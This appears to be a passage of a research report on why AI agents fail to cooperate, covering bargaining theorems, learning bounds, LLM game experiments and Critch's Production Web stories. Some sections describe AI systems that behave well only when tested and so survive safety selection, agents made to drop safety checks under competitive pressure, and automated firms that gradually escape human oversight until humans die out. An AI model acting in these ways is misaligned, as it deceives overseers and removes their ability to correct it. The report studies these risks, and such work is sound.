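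In the general set-up, as in Fearon's example, two parties dispute a divisible prize worth 1, and a party that fights gets its probability of winning, p, minus its cost of fighting, c. The parties have a **common prior**, which means they start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of types is. Agreements are **voluntary**, so either party can refuse a settlement and fight if it expects to do better, given what it has learned during the negotiation. The parties need not be states. The fight could be a lawsuit between two firms whose AI agents failed to settle, if the payoffs have this form.

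### When only the costs of fighting are private

Fey and Ramsay prove that some procedures avoid war entirely when both parties know each side's probability of winning but not the other's cost of fighting. For example, an arbitrator can offer each party a share equal to its probability of winning. If A would win with probability 0.6, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. War would give them the same amounts on average, minus their costs, so both accept the offer, whatever their costs.

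Other procedures can still lead to war. Suppose each party would win with probability 0.5, A's cost is 0.1, and B's cost is either 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. The arbitrator would split the prize evenly. But suppose A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer instead. B always accepts an offer of 0.5, which leaves A with 0.5. B accepts an offer of 0.1 only if its cost is high. A then gets 0.9 if B accepts and 0.4 from war if B refuses, an average of 0.65. A therefore makes the low offer, and war follows half the time.

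A would therefore oppose the arbitrator. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, study the case in which only one party has private information. They prove that the other party, if it could choose the bargaining procedure, would choose an ultimatum or another procedure with the same result. They also find that ultimatums did not significantly predict which international crises ended in war. They explain this by arguing that parties who bargain well reach the same level of risk in other ways.

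Under a procedure that guarantees peace, a party also cannot gain from its willingness to fight. If the cost of fighting can be as low as zero, every type of a given party must expect the same share in an always-peaceful equilibrium, and that share must equal the party's probability of winning. If low-cost types got better terms, high-cost types would imitate them, since doing so would carry no risk of war.

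### When strength is private

Now suppose that the costs are known but strength is private. Each party is strong or weak with equal probability. Equals each win with probability 0.5, and a strong party beats a weak one with probability 0.8. Let fighting cost each party 0.1. If the parties knew each other's strength, they could always find a split that both prefer to fighting:

| Match | Payoffs from fighting | A split both prefer |
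|---|---|---|
| Strong against strong | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Strong against weak | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Weak against weak | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |

But a procedure that applied these splits using the parties' own reports of their strength would fail. A weak party that reported honestly would get 0.375 on average (0.25 against a strong opponent and 0.5 against a weak one), while one that claimed to be strong would get 0.625 (0.5 and 0.75).

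No other procedure can guarantee peace here either. The argument has three steps, for any cost c:

1. If war never happens, every type of a party must expect the same share. Otherwise, the type with the worse terms would imitate the type with the better ones.
2. A strong party expects to win with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, so it must get at least 0.65 − c on average to forgo fighting. By step 1, a weak party must get the same.
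3. This applies to both parties, and their shares add up to 1. So 2(0.65 − c) can be at most 1, which requires c to be at least 0.15.

At a cost of 0.1, each party would need 0.55, so the prize is too small to satisfy both. Fey and Ramsay's general theorem gives the same answer. It rules out guaranteed peace when the combined costs are below a threshold. The threshold is the strongest A's average probability of winning, minus A's average probability of winning against the strongest B. In this example, it is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, or 0.15 per party.

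Some wars deter weak parties from claiming to be strong. Suppose each party is equally likely to be strong or weak. Two parties that both claim to be strong must fight, a strong party gets 0.7 against a weak one, and two weak parties split evenly. An honest weak party averages 0.4. If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.7 against a weak opponent but only 0.1 from a war against a strong one. That also averages 0.4, so it gains nothing by lying. A strong party also gains nothing by claiming to be weak. This procedure leads to war in a quarter of all cases, always between two strong parties that would both have preferred an even split.

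The proof also suggests some ways to avoid conflict. A third party can subsidize a settlement. If fighting costs each party 0.1, a subsidy of 0.1 would cover the gap between the 1.1 that the parties require and the 1 available. Fey and Ramsay note that when fighting costs little, the subsidy needed can approach the value of the whole prize. The parties can also agree before they learn their own strength, when each expects only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting and so would accept a binding even split.

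Software agents may also be able to prove facts about themselves, as proposed in the work on readable code. If strong agents can prove their strength, weak ones can't pass for strong as they do in step 1, and each pair can use the splits in the table. But an agent may weaken itself by revealing why it is strong, as Japan would have done in 1904 by revealing its war plans.

### From a possible war to a predicted one

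When costs are above the threshold, Fey and Ramsay show only that some peaceful procedure exists. To predict what will happen, an analyst has to choose a game. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, analyse one in which a party of known strength makes a single offer to an opponent that may be strong or weak. The party making the offer gambles on a low one if the probability of a strong opponent is at most

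k = (p_s − p_w) / (p_s − p_w + c₁ + c₂),

where p_s and p_w are the strong and weak opponents' probabilities of winning. War then happens whenever the opponent turns out to be strong.

Suppose a strong opponent would win with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.5, and fighting costs each party 0.1. Then k = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If the opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak, the game predicts a low offer, which leads to war half the time. Yet a fixed split that gave the opponent 0.7 would always prevent war. Even a strong opponent would get no more than 0.7 by fighting, and the other party would get 0.3 instead of the 0.25 it expects from war. The game-free theorem correctly allows for peace here, but an analyst can't use it to predict that an ultimatum would lead to war half the time.

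"Every procedure" also means only those procedures that meet the theorem's conditions. Slantchev and Tarar criticise a 2007 paper by Fey and Ramsay in which war never occurs. In that paper's games, either party can impose peace on an opponent that strictly prefers war, and Slantchev and Tarar argue that this assumption alone produces the result. Fey and Ramsay's later theorem assumes instead that either party can refuse peace. Either assumption could fit AI agents, depending on whether the platform lets an agent walk away.

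Fey and Kenkel's results do not cover bargaining moves that change the payoffs of fighting, such as a surprise attack. They therefore would not apply to an AI system that used a negotiation to map its opponent's defences.

### Bounds that hold for any learner with low regret

Another kind of general result bounds how bad an outcome can get when the rules of the game are fixed but the agents may learn in many different ways. The **price of anarchy** is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost the agents could achieve together. A price of 1 means that self-interest does not raise the total cost.

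*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives a small example. Four agents each choose one of six resources, and each agent's loss equals the number of agents using its resource, including itself. If they all choose different resources, each loses 1, the best possible result. If each chooses at random, it expects to share with 3 × 1/6 = 0.5 others, so its expected loss is 1.5. This is also an equilibrium, because no resource has a lower expected loss than the others. Each agent's expected loss is 50% higher than it needed to be, so this is a cooperation failure by this report's definition.

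Agents that are still learning may never reach an equilibrium, so Roughgarden uses a weaker condition, that each agent's regret vanishes. An agent's **regret** is its average cost minus the average cost it would have had by always taking the best single action, with everyone else's actions unchanged. Regret vanishes if this difference shrinks to zero or below as the rounds go on. Several simple learning algorithms guarantee this, and different agents can use different ones.

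The bound applies to games that Roughgarden calls smooth. Let C(s) be the total cost of outcome s. A game is smooth if there are constants λ > 0 and μ < 1 such that, for any two outcomes s and s*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s).

Each term on the left is what agent i would pay if it alone switched from its action in s to its action in s*. The inequality limits how much the agents' actions can raise one another's costs. The proof is short:

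1. Let s* be the outcome with the lowest total cost.
2. Because regret vanishes, each agent pays on average no more than it would have paid by always playing its part of s*, apart from an error that shrinks to zero.
3. Adding this up over all agents and applying the inequality, the average total cost is at most λ C(s*) plus μ times the average total cost itself.
4. Rearranging, the average total cost is at most λ / (1 − μ) times the best possible.

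In congestion games, where agents share resources such as roads, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 work whenever each resource's cost rises linearly with the number of users. The average total cost is then at most 2.5 times the optimum. In the example above, this bound is 10, while random choice produces a total cost of 6. A version of the bound also covers near-equilibria. If no agent's cost exceeds 1.1 times what it could get by switching, the average total cost is at most about 2.9 times the optimum.

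A bound that covers more behaviour can be looser. In congestion games where each agent picks one road from a shared set of parallel roads, and travel time is again a straight-line function of traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 for equilibria in which no agent randomises. Smoothness arguments cannot prove a bound that low, because their bounds also cover equilibria with randomising, which can be worse. For some games in which agents build a network by choosing their own links, there is no smoothness bound.

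Requiring vanishing regret also excludes some agents that avoid cooperation failures. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this report, defecting brings 1 more than cooperating in every round, whatever the other player does. An agent's average regret therefore equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates, so agents with vanishing regret end up in mutual defection. Two agents that play tit-for-tat and cooperate forever each have a regret of 1 per round, because the regret calculation leaves out the retaliation that defecting would have provoked.

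Language-model agents do not reliably avoid regret. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that they tended to cooperate when they could, both when sharing a network and in a Cournot game, where firms choose how much to produce. Producers that jointly hold back output have positive regret because each could earn more by producing more while the others' output stayed the same. The results also depended on the prompt and the model.

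The way a prompt presents the history of play can affect how agents behave. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had identical language-model agents repeatedly choose routes through a network. The agents came closer to equilibrium when the prompt summarised past rounds, told them their regret instead of their raw payoff, and gave them less information about others' choices. The network exhibits Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can slow every driver's journey once all of them adjust. In such a network, learning to play the equilibrium may lead agents into a cooperation failure.

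*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows, under different conditions, that play in an endlessly repeated game eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and learn to respond well to how they expect others to play. The result also applies to many kinds of agent, but a repeated game can have both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria.

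### Do AI systems share a prior?

Fey and Ramsay's theorem about strength assumes that the parties agree on how likely each type is and on how types determine the probability of winning. Clifton questions both assumptions. If the parties disagree about these numbers, they have to settle that disagreement before the dispute itself, which may start a regress of bargaining problems. He suggests that a trusted third party could estimate the numbers from public data, but the parties would first have to agree on whom to trust. Costs are probably private too, and Fey and Ramsay leave for further research the case where both strength and costs are private.

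An experiment with older models suggests how large such disagreements could be. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten language models from early 2025 or earlier debated one another in pairs and privately rated their chances of winning. Since only one side can win, the two ratings should add up to about 100%. The average rating was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote before seeing their opponent's case, and 83.3% after the last round. The models became more confident as they read the other side's arguments, when their estimates should have moved closer together.

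Suppose two agents in a dispute were this confident. If each expects to win with probability 0.729, a split can satisfy both only if fighting costs each at least 0.23. At 0.833, the cost must be at least 0.33. Both thresholds are higher than the 0.15 in the strength example, and they come from overconfidence rather than secrets about strength. Sharing information honestly might not help, because the agents might interpret the same evidence differently.

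Some of this overconfidence may be easy to correct. When Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves and told them their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the models' average confidence started at 50% and rose only to 57.1%. Arguing for a position also differs from estimating the outcome of a fight, and newer models may be better calibrated.

Goldstein expects information failures to be especially likely between humans and AI systems because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and humans and AIs analyse information differently. The difficulty of measuring capabilities becomes a problem when one side knows more than the other or when they draw different conclusions. But if both sides are equally unsure who would win, they can still agree on a probability and divide the prize accordingly.

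The theorem also assumes that parties maximise their expected payoff, so a weak party will pose as strong whenever this raises its payoff. The first step of the proof fails for agents that never misrepresent their strength, so two such agents could always find a peaceful split. However, an owner choosing between an honest agent and a bluffing one has the same incentive to choose the bluffing one. In the procedure that asked the parties for their strength, bluffing raised a weak party's average payoff from 0.375 to 0.625. Training agents to be honest therefore helps only if their owners cannot gain by undoing the training, or choose not to undo it.

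### Generality against precision

The biologist Richard Levins described a similar trade-off in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He argued that a model cannot maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. His remedy, now called **robustness analysis**, is to study the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. A conclusion they all share is less likely to depend on any one simplification.

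The revelation principle goes further than this by covering all procedures instead of a sample. But all those procedures share a prior, a fixed set of war payoffs and rational players, so their agreement is no evidence that these assumptions are true. To check whether the result depends on the assumptions, an analyst would have to vary them, as the calculation with overconfident agents does.

Fey and Ramsay accept that more general results give less specific predictions. They endorse Banks's two-step approach, which first establishes what holds in every game and then uses a particular game to predict behaviour under its rules. The second step may be feasible for AI agents on a known trading platform, because the platform's rules are written down, but only the first may be possible for a confrontation between future systems.

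Clifton warns that naively applying idealised models of rationality may do more harm than good, and notes that some critics have said this of formal methods in Cold War strategy. The theorem about strength could be misused in this way. In the example, raising each party's loss from fighting from 0.1 to 0.2 makes guaranteed peace possible, and a planner might take this as an argument for more destructive weapons. But two agents as overconfident as the debaters in their last round would still fight, and the war would destroy twice as much.

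## Can competition cause the failure whichever agents take part?

The theorem about private strength covers every bargaining procedure, but it assumes that the players have fixed goals and pursue them rationally. Competition may produce a bad outcome even when neither assumption is true, by driving out companies that hold back.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed this idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A **robust agent-agnostic process** tends to play out the same way regardless of which agents carry out which steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Whoever is in front chooses the path and the rest follow, so the process does not depend on who fills which role. Critch adds that it is sometimes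 easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one member.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained in a comment (as tkgilbert) that "agent-agnostic" refers to settings where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. In a market like this, an analyst would look at monopolies, unions and regulators before studying any one firm.

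### The Production Web

Critch illustrates the idea with a story called the Production Web, in four versions. In the first, technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from other companies. They sell people many cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Production eventually uses up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

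The other versions change who does what, but they have the same ending:

| Version | Who automates what | How human institutions fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first, then engineers | Companies switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors little to examine |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first, then managers | As in 1a |
| 1c | As in 1a, but many banks automate too | Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose economic weight |
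| 1d | Automated organisations use bargaining software to broker deals | Within 150 days they have deals with almost every major company, before governments can coordinate |

The four stories show what it means to call the process robust, but they are not evidence that it is, because one author wrote them all and gave them the same ending. Their plausibility depends on the competitive pressure to produce that they share. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to faster rivals, then either automates or shrinks. Either way, the automated share of production rises. Someone who has identified such a loop can predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing which jobs will go first.

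Critch applies the same reasoning to war. In the example, two countries each threaten total retaliation if their warning systems detect an attack, and one system malfunctions. War follows whether the system retaliates automatically or gives a false alarm to people who have instructions to retaliate. More reliable sensors would make such a war less likely, but so would reducing the distrust that led both countries to rely on these threats.

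These stories allow two explanations, which Critch considers compatible in the way that chemical and biological accounts of the human body are. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents each contributed to the disaster, so the natural remedy is to give all of them strong preferences against human marginalisation and extinction. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competition gradually excluded humans from control, so the remedy is to reduce competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary, but leaves open how much competitive pressure is tolerable. He also notes that some agent-agnostic processes are beneficial, and endorses a proposal to use market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

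### Selection without choice

Evolutionary game theory can make the argument about competition precise. A simple model has a large population in which some agents always cooperate and the rest always defect. They meet at random and play the charitable funds' Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns 2x on average and a defector earns 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x, so defectors earn 1 more whatever x is.

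Now suppose that each type grows in proportion to its payoff. This rule is called **replicator dynamics**. The average payoff in the population is x × 2x + (1 − x)(1 + 2x) = 1 + x, so the cooperators' share in the next round is

x × 2x / (1 + x).

Starting with 90% cooperators, two steps give:

| Round | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
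| Start | 0.900 | 1.80 | 2.80 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.853 | 1.71 | 2.71 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 0.785 | 1.57 | 2.57 | 1.78 |

After eight rounds, fewer than 2% of the agents cooperate and the average payoff is close to 1. Even the winning defectors end up with about 1 each, less than the 1.80 that a cooperator earned at the start.

Unlike the dominance argument, the argument from competition doesn't require agents to pick the action that is better for them. Cooperators' share shrinks whether they cooperate out of kindness, by habit or by mistake. But "payoff" now means growth, such as the number of copies, customers or dollars an agent gains, and an agent or its owner may want something else. The end state is a cooperation failure only if the parties care about that growth, or about something that declines with it.

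The result also depends on random mixing. Suppose agents spend a fraction r of their meetings with their own type and the rest with random partners. Cooperators then earn 2r − 1 more than defectors, so their share of the population grows if r is above 1/2. Agents that can recognise and choose their partners might reach that level. An agent that reads its counterpart's code or remembers the counterpart's past behaviour is a third type, which the two-type calculation leaves out. Selection can increase cooperation once such mechanisms exist.

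Another assumption is that success leads to copying and that the copies behave like the original. Markets meet this condition only roughly. A reviewer who otherwise praised Critch's post objected that its stories depend on a large part of the economy always making the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation.

Finally, the payoffs have to stay the same while the population changes. A fine of 2 for each defection would reduce a defector's payoff to 2x − 1, 1 less than a cooperator's, and the same dynamics would spread cooperation. Critch's agent-agnostic remedy amounts to changing the payoffs like this. It can work without changing any agent's character, but someone has to be able to impose the fine.

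### Are the companies misaligned with their owners?

In the comments on Critch's post, several researchers disputed the stories. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected that the failures seemed to happen because the AI systems were not aligned with their own users or owners. She accepted that systems aligned with different users might reach an outcome that is worse for all of them, but she did not see this in the stories.

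Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked why a company that served its shareholders would maximise production. An aligned company would also automate, trade and produce efficiently, but it would spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If food and oxygen were running out, it would focus on securing them. He also asked why an aligned chief executive would not simply explain the situation to the board.

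Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly checks its decisions with its board. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the system to hold fewer. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to make a deal, and Critch points to antitrust law as an obstacle. Small departures from alignment can also add up. A system that is right with probability 0.9999 at each of a million independent steps has practically no chance of getting them all right.

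Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. So part of the dispute is about what counts as misalignment. The boards do face a Prisoner's Dilemma if skipping the meetings is better for each company whatever the others do, but all would prefer that everyone held them. However, they are tempted to skip the meetings because keeping the system aligned takes effort. If alignment research made the meetings unnecessary or meant they took very little effort, the boards would gain little by skipping them.

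Critch accepted that better alignment methods would make the trade-off less tempting. He expected technology companies to work on them anyway, so he thought an additional researcher could do more good by studying how companies and countries can bargain. Christiano thought aligning single systems was the easiest way to make progress. His *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, posted shortly afterwards, is similar to Critch's story in many ways but presents the disaster as a failure of alignment. Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories for an alignment newsletter, judged that neither would be very plausible if people solved either the alignment problem or the coordination problem.

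*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to what Kosoy was looking for. On a Friday evening in 2027, three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices to match the apparent demand. Each system does what its objective requires, but hundreds of people cannot eat out even though officially full restaurants have empty tables.

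The scenario is invented, and Christiano could object that a system aligned with a diner's wishes would not use such a crude objective. But if a system that stops making phantom bookings gets fewer tables for its users while its rivals continue, even a perfectly loyal system has a reason to keep making them. Trivedi and colleagues also point to real cases, including pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without communicating. They measure alignment against a system's specification, a lower standard than Christiano's, so their cases show that meeting a specification is not enough, but not that serving the owner's real interests would also fail.

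### How large is the disadvantage?

Christiano's other main objection was that preserving human values costs too little for competition to eliminate them. A company or country has to spend some of its income on keeping people safe and well instead of investing it. Christiano estimated that if the average saver reinvests 99% of its income and a more humane one reinvests 95%, the humane saver's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to the rate of saving, the share falls by only about 31%, because 10,000 raised to the power −0.04/0.99 is about 0.69. He added that taxes typically transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers.

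Replicator dynamics are consistent with both sides of this argument. In the table above, cooperators start with a payoff 36% below that of defectors, so they decline quickly. If they grew only 1% less per round than defectors, their share would take about 219 rounds to fall from 90% to 50%, and with a disadvantage of 0.1% it would take about 2,200. A permanent disadvantage eventually drives out cooperators if nothing offsets it, but this may take too long to matter.

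Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny. He expected the advantage from ignoring human values to be larger early on, while companies and countries were still racing to automate. In his example, two rival cultures both want to preserve human values, but a subculture in one of them cares only about efficiency. This subculture makes its host more productive, the other culture feels forced to allow a similar one, and each step is too small to alarm the leaders.

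Christiano asked why people who value power for its own sake would outcompete people who value human flourishing but also invest to have influence later. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence may be to copy or fund the efficiency-minded groups. Those groups might also cooperate with one another more easily than their hosts could, because simple goals such as maximising production are easier to bargain over than complicated human values.

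Christiano doubted that competition would favour this kind of cooperation. If American and Chinese companies make the same product, an American company that gives its know-how to Chinese rivals will do worse than one that sells it. Selection should therefore favour selling, which also serves American interests. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if this benefited both, but aligned companies could make the same deal. The exchange did not produce a clear example of cooperation that production-maximisers could use but their human-minded competitors could not. Critch's argument depends on such an example if the direct competitive disadvantage of human values is as small as Christiano believes.

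### Could aligned systems arrange a way out?

Kosoy also argued that people with well-aligned AI could ask it to design cooperative AI for them. Even uncooperative systems would have an incentive to rewrite themselves as cooperative ones if they saw some chance that others would do the same. Program games show how this kind of conditional cooperation could work. But skilled designers would still have to verify one another's code and choose among many possible deals, and their owners might disagree about what is fair.

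Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, applied the argument to governments. He put the yearly output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. A handful of powers could therefore force a slowdown and sacrifice a lot for safety while staying ahead of smaller rivals. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that unrestrained competition was going to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. Shulman concluded that aligning individual systems reasonably well would remove most of the risk, although he accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers.

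Another commenter described how a war could start without anyone intending to take such a risk. Leaders overestimate their AI systems' competence in military strategy and delegate decisions to them. The systems sincerely recommend commitments to retaliate instantly, which an accident then triggers. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly delegate so much to such incompetent systems. Shulman also expected that an AI powerful enough for the job would forecast the danger.

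Critch put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom this century at 10% or more. In this scenario, two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology until humans die out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. In *All of Andrew_Critch's Comments + Replies*, he later gave a 35% chance of extinction through a loss of control over AI, and a further 50% chance of extinction through "industrial dehumanization" without such a loss of control. These are personal judgements, and the two sets of estimates use different categories, but he still considered gradual replacement by industry the larger danger.

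Much of the disagreement is about facts that neither the stories nor the equations establish. The sides disagree about how much growth a company gives up by keeping its systems under human supervision, particularly in the early years of automation, and whether that supervision takes a few people a couple of days or gets harder as the systems improve. They also disagree about whether governments would notice a gradual loss of control in time to reverse it, and whether governments could then hold each other to an agreement.

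### Selection among deployed agents

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the selection argument to AI agents that developers copy, modify and replace. It warns that each agent may be adequately safe by itself while competition in the population favours unsafe collective behaviour. Tests of individual agents could miss such a change. In the replicator example, no agent changes its behaviour, so each type would get the same test results even as the share of cooperators fell from 90% to below 2%. The paper therefore recommends monitoring the whole population. It also points out that an attacker could deliberately create competitive pressure to make agents sacrifice safety checks for performance.

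Developers can select for safety as well as performance by keeping only the models that pass a safety test, but *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) argues that this creates pressure to appear aligned. Suppose that 50 of 100 candidate models are aligned, 25 misbehave openly and 25 behave well only when tested. A test that removes the openly misbehaving models raises the aligned share from 50% to 67%. It also raises the deceptive share from 25% to 33%, and repeating the test removes none of the deceptive models.

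Alignment can also give a lineage of AI systems a competitive advantage. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a case in which alignment reduces an AI lineage's immediate reproduction but hedges against systematic risk, meaning shocks that hit a whole lineage at once. Long-run success depends on compounded growth, which can differ from average growth. Suppose, for illustration, that an unaligned lineage triples in good years and shrinks to a fifth of its size in bad ones, while an aligned lineage doubles in good years and keeps 80% of its size in bad ones. If good and bad years are equally common, the unaligned lineage has the higher average multiplier, 1.6 against 1.4. But over one good and one bad year, it shrinks to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its original size, while the aligned lineage grows to 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times its original size.

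This effect arises only if the lineages that practise alignment gain an advantage over those that don't. It isn't enough that humans and AI systems both benefit from alignment, because the other lineages could then share the benefits without giving anything up. In the model, selection favours no alignment at all if what the paper calls targeting accuracy falls below a minimum.

*Interactive Alignment* (2026) examines which principles would keep a population of agents aligned despite constant mutation and selection. It represents an agent's constitution as a few parameters that govern how the agent trades and expands, and looks for populations that are evolutionarily stable, meaning they return to their previous state after a small disturbance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a population of defectors is stable because a few cooperators soon disappear, but a population of cooperators is not,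 because a single defector earns more than they do and multiplies. The paper is inspired by human societies whose members enforce altruism even at a loss to themselves. Enforcement lowers the payoff from defecting, but it also lowers the enforcers' own payoff, so agents that cooperate and leave the punishing to others may outgrow the enforcers.

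## Do results proved for rational agents hold for actual AI systems?

Enforcement, repetition and contracts can all make it in an agent's interest to cooperate, but an agent responds to this only if it understands the incentive and acts on it. Language models have often failed to do so. Some cooperated when doing so did not raise their payoff, and others defected when cooperation would have raised it.

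### From forgiving models to free riders

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. A model's moves could not influence such an opponent, so defecting in every round would have earned the most. Yet Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 mostly cooperated when the opponent defected less than about 30% of the time, and were more forgiving than people usually are. Llama 3 was closer to human players. It cooperated less than 30% of the time with any opponent that sometimes defected, but almost always with one that always cooperated.

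Some of this forgiveness was probably a failure to use the record of play. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when its prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the whole history, it gradually returned to cooperating and did so fully after round 50. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related weakness in GPT-4, which could predict an opponent's alternating moves when asked but did not act on the prediction.

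Many of the reasoning models that followed, which work through a problem step by step before answering, cooperated less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in one-shot games, with 100 trials of each game. In the public goods game, four players each decide whether to pay into a fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among all four. The table gives the number of trials in which each model cooperated.

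| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 already defected without reasoning. Prompting could have a similar effect. GPT-4o's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when it had to work through 15 steps first.

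Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. The results followed the pattern of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but groups of only o1 agents earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o agents.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose to join either a group without sanctions or one whose members could reward and punish one another, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and nearly always joined the group with sanctions. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and joined it only 28% of the time.

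Enforcement could also waste the gains from cooperation. With its reasoning set to high, o3-mini contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned 37 per round, less than the 40 each player would have earned if no one had contributed. Punishment is probably the reason, since each token spent on it took three more from the target.

### How a mechanism can make cooperation rational

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. A **cooperation mechanism** is an addition to a game that can make cooperation an equilibrium. The ones they tested leave players free to act as they could before and add no value from outside. They tried them in four social dilemmas:

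- The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the charitable funds' game: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects.
- The Traveler's Dilemma allows claims from 2 to 5, with a bonus and penalty of 2.
- The public goods game has three players. Contributing costs a player 1 and gives 0.5 to each of the three, including the contributor.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares. But sharing is never in the second player's interest, so the first should not invest, and both get 4.

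The mechanisms work as follows:

- **Repetition**: the same players meet again and remember earlier rounds.
- **Reputation**: partners change every round, but each player sees its partner's record. In the full version, it also sees the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- **Mediation**: players may let a mediator act for them. Everyone knows in advance what the mediator will do for each possible number of players who delegate.
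- **Contracts**: players agree on payments to one another that depend on their actions. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

Tewolde and colleagues left out non-binding talk, one player's public commitment to a strategy, and third parties that only recommend actions. Defection stays dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma under each of these.

The main theorem applies to any game in which the players each choose once, at the same time. If a combination of actions gives every player a better payoff than some Nash equilibrium of the game, all four mechanisms can support the better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and full reputation also need a high enough **continuation probability**, the chance after each round that there will be another.

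The proof for repetition uses a strategy called **grim trigger**, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma use this strategy, and let δ be the probability that the game continues to another round.

1. If both keep cooperating, each expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which equals 2 / (1 − δ).
2. A player that defects gets 3 now. Its partner then defects in every later round, so the most it can get is 1 per round, for a total of 3 + δ / (1 − δ).
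3. Cooperating is at least as good if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.
4. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever. Cooperating would bring 0 instead of 1 and change nothing later, so both carry out the punishment. The threat is therefore credible.

In the general Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is (T − R) / (T − P). The study used a continuation probability of 0.8, at which lasting cooperation is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7.

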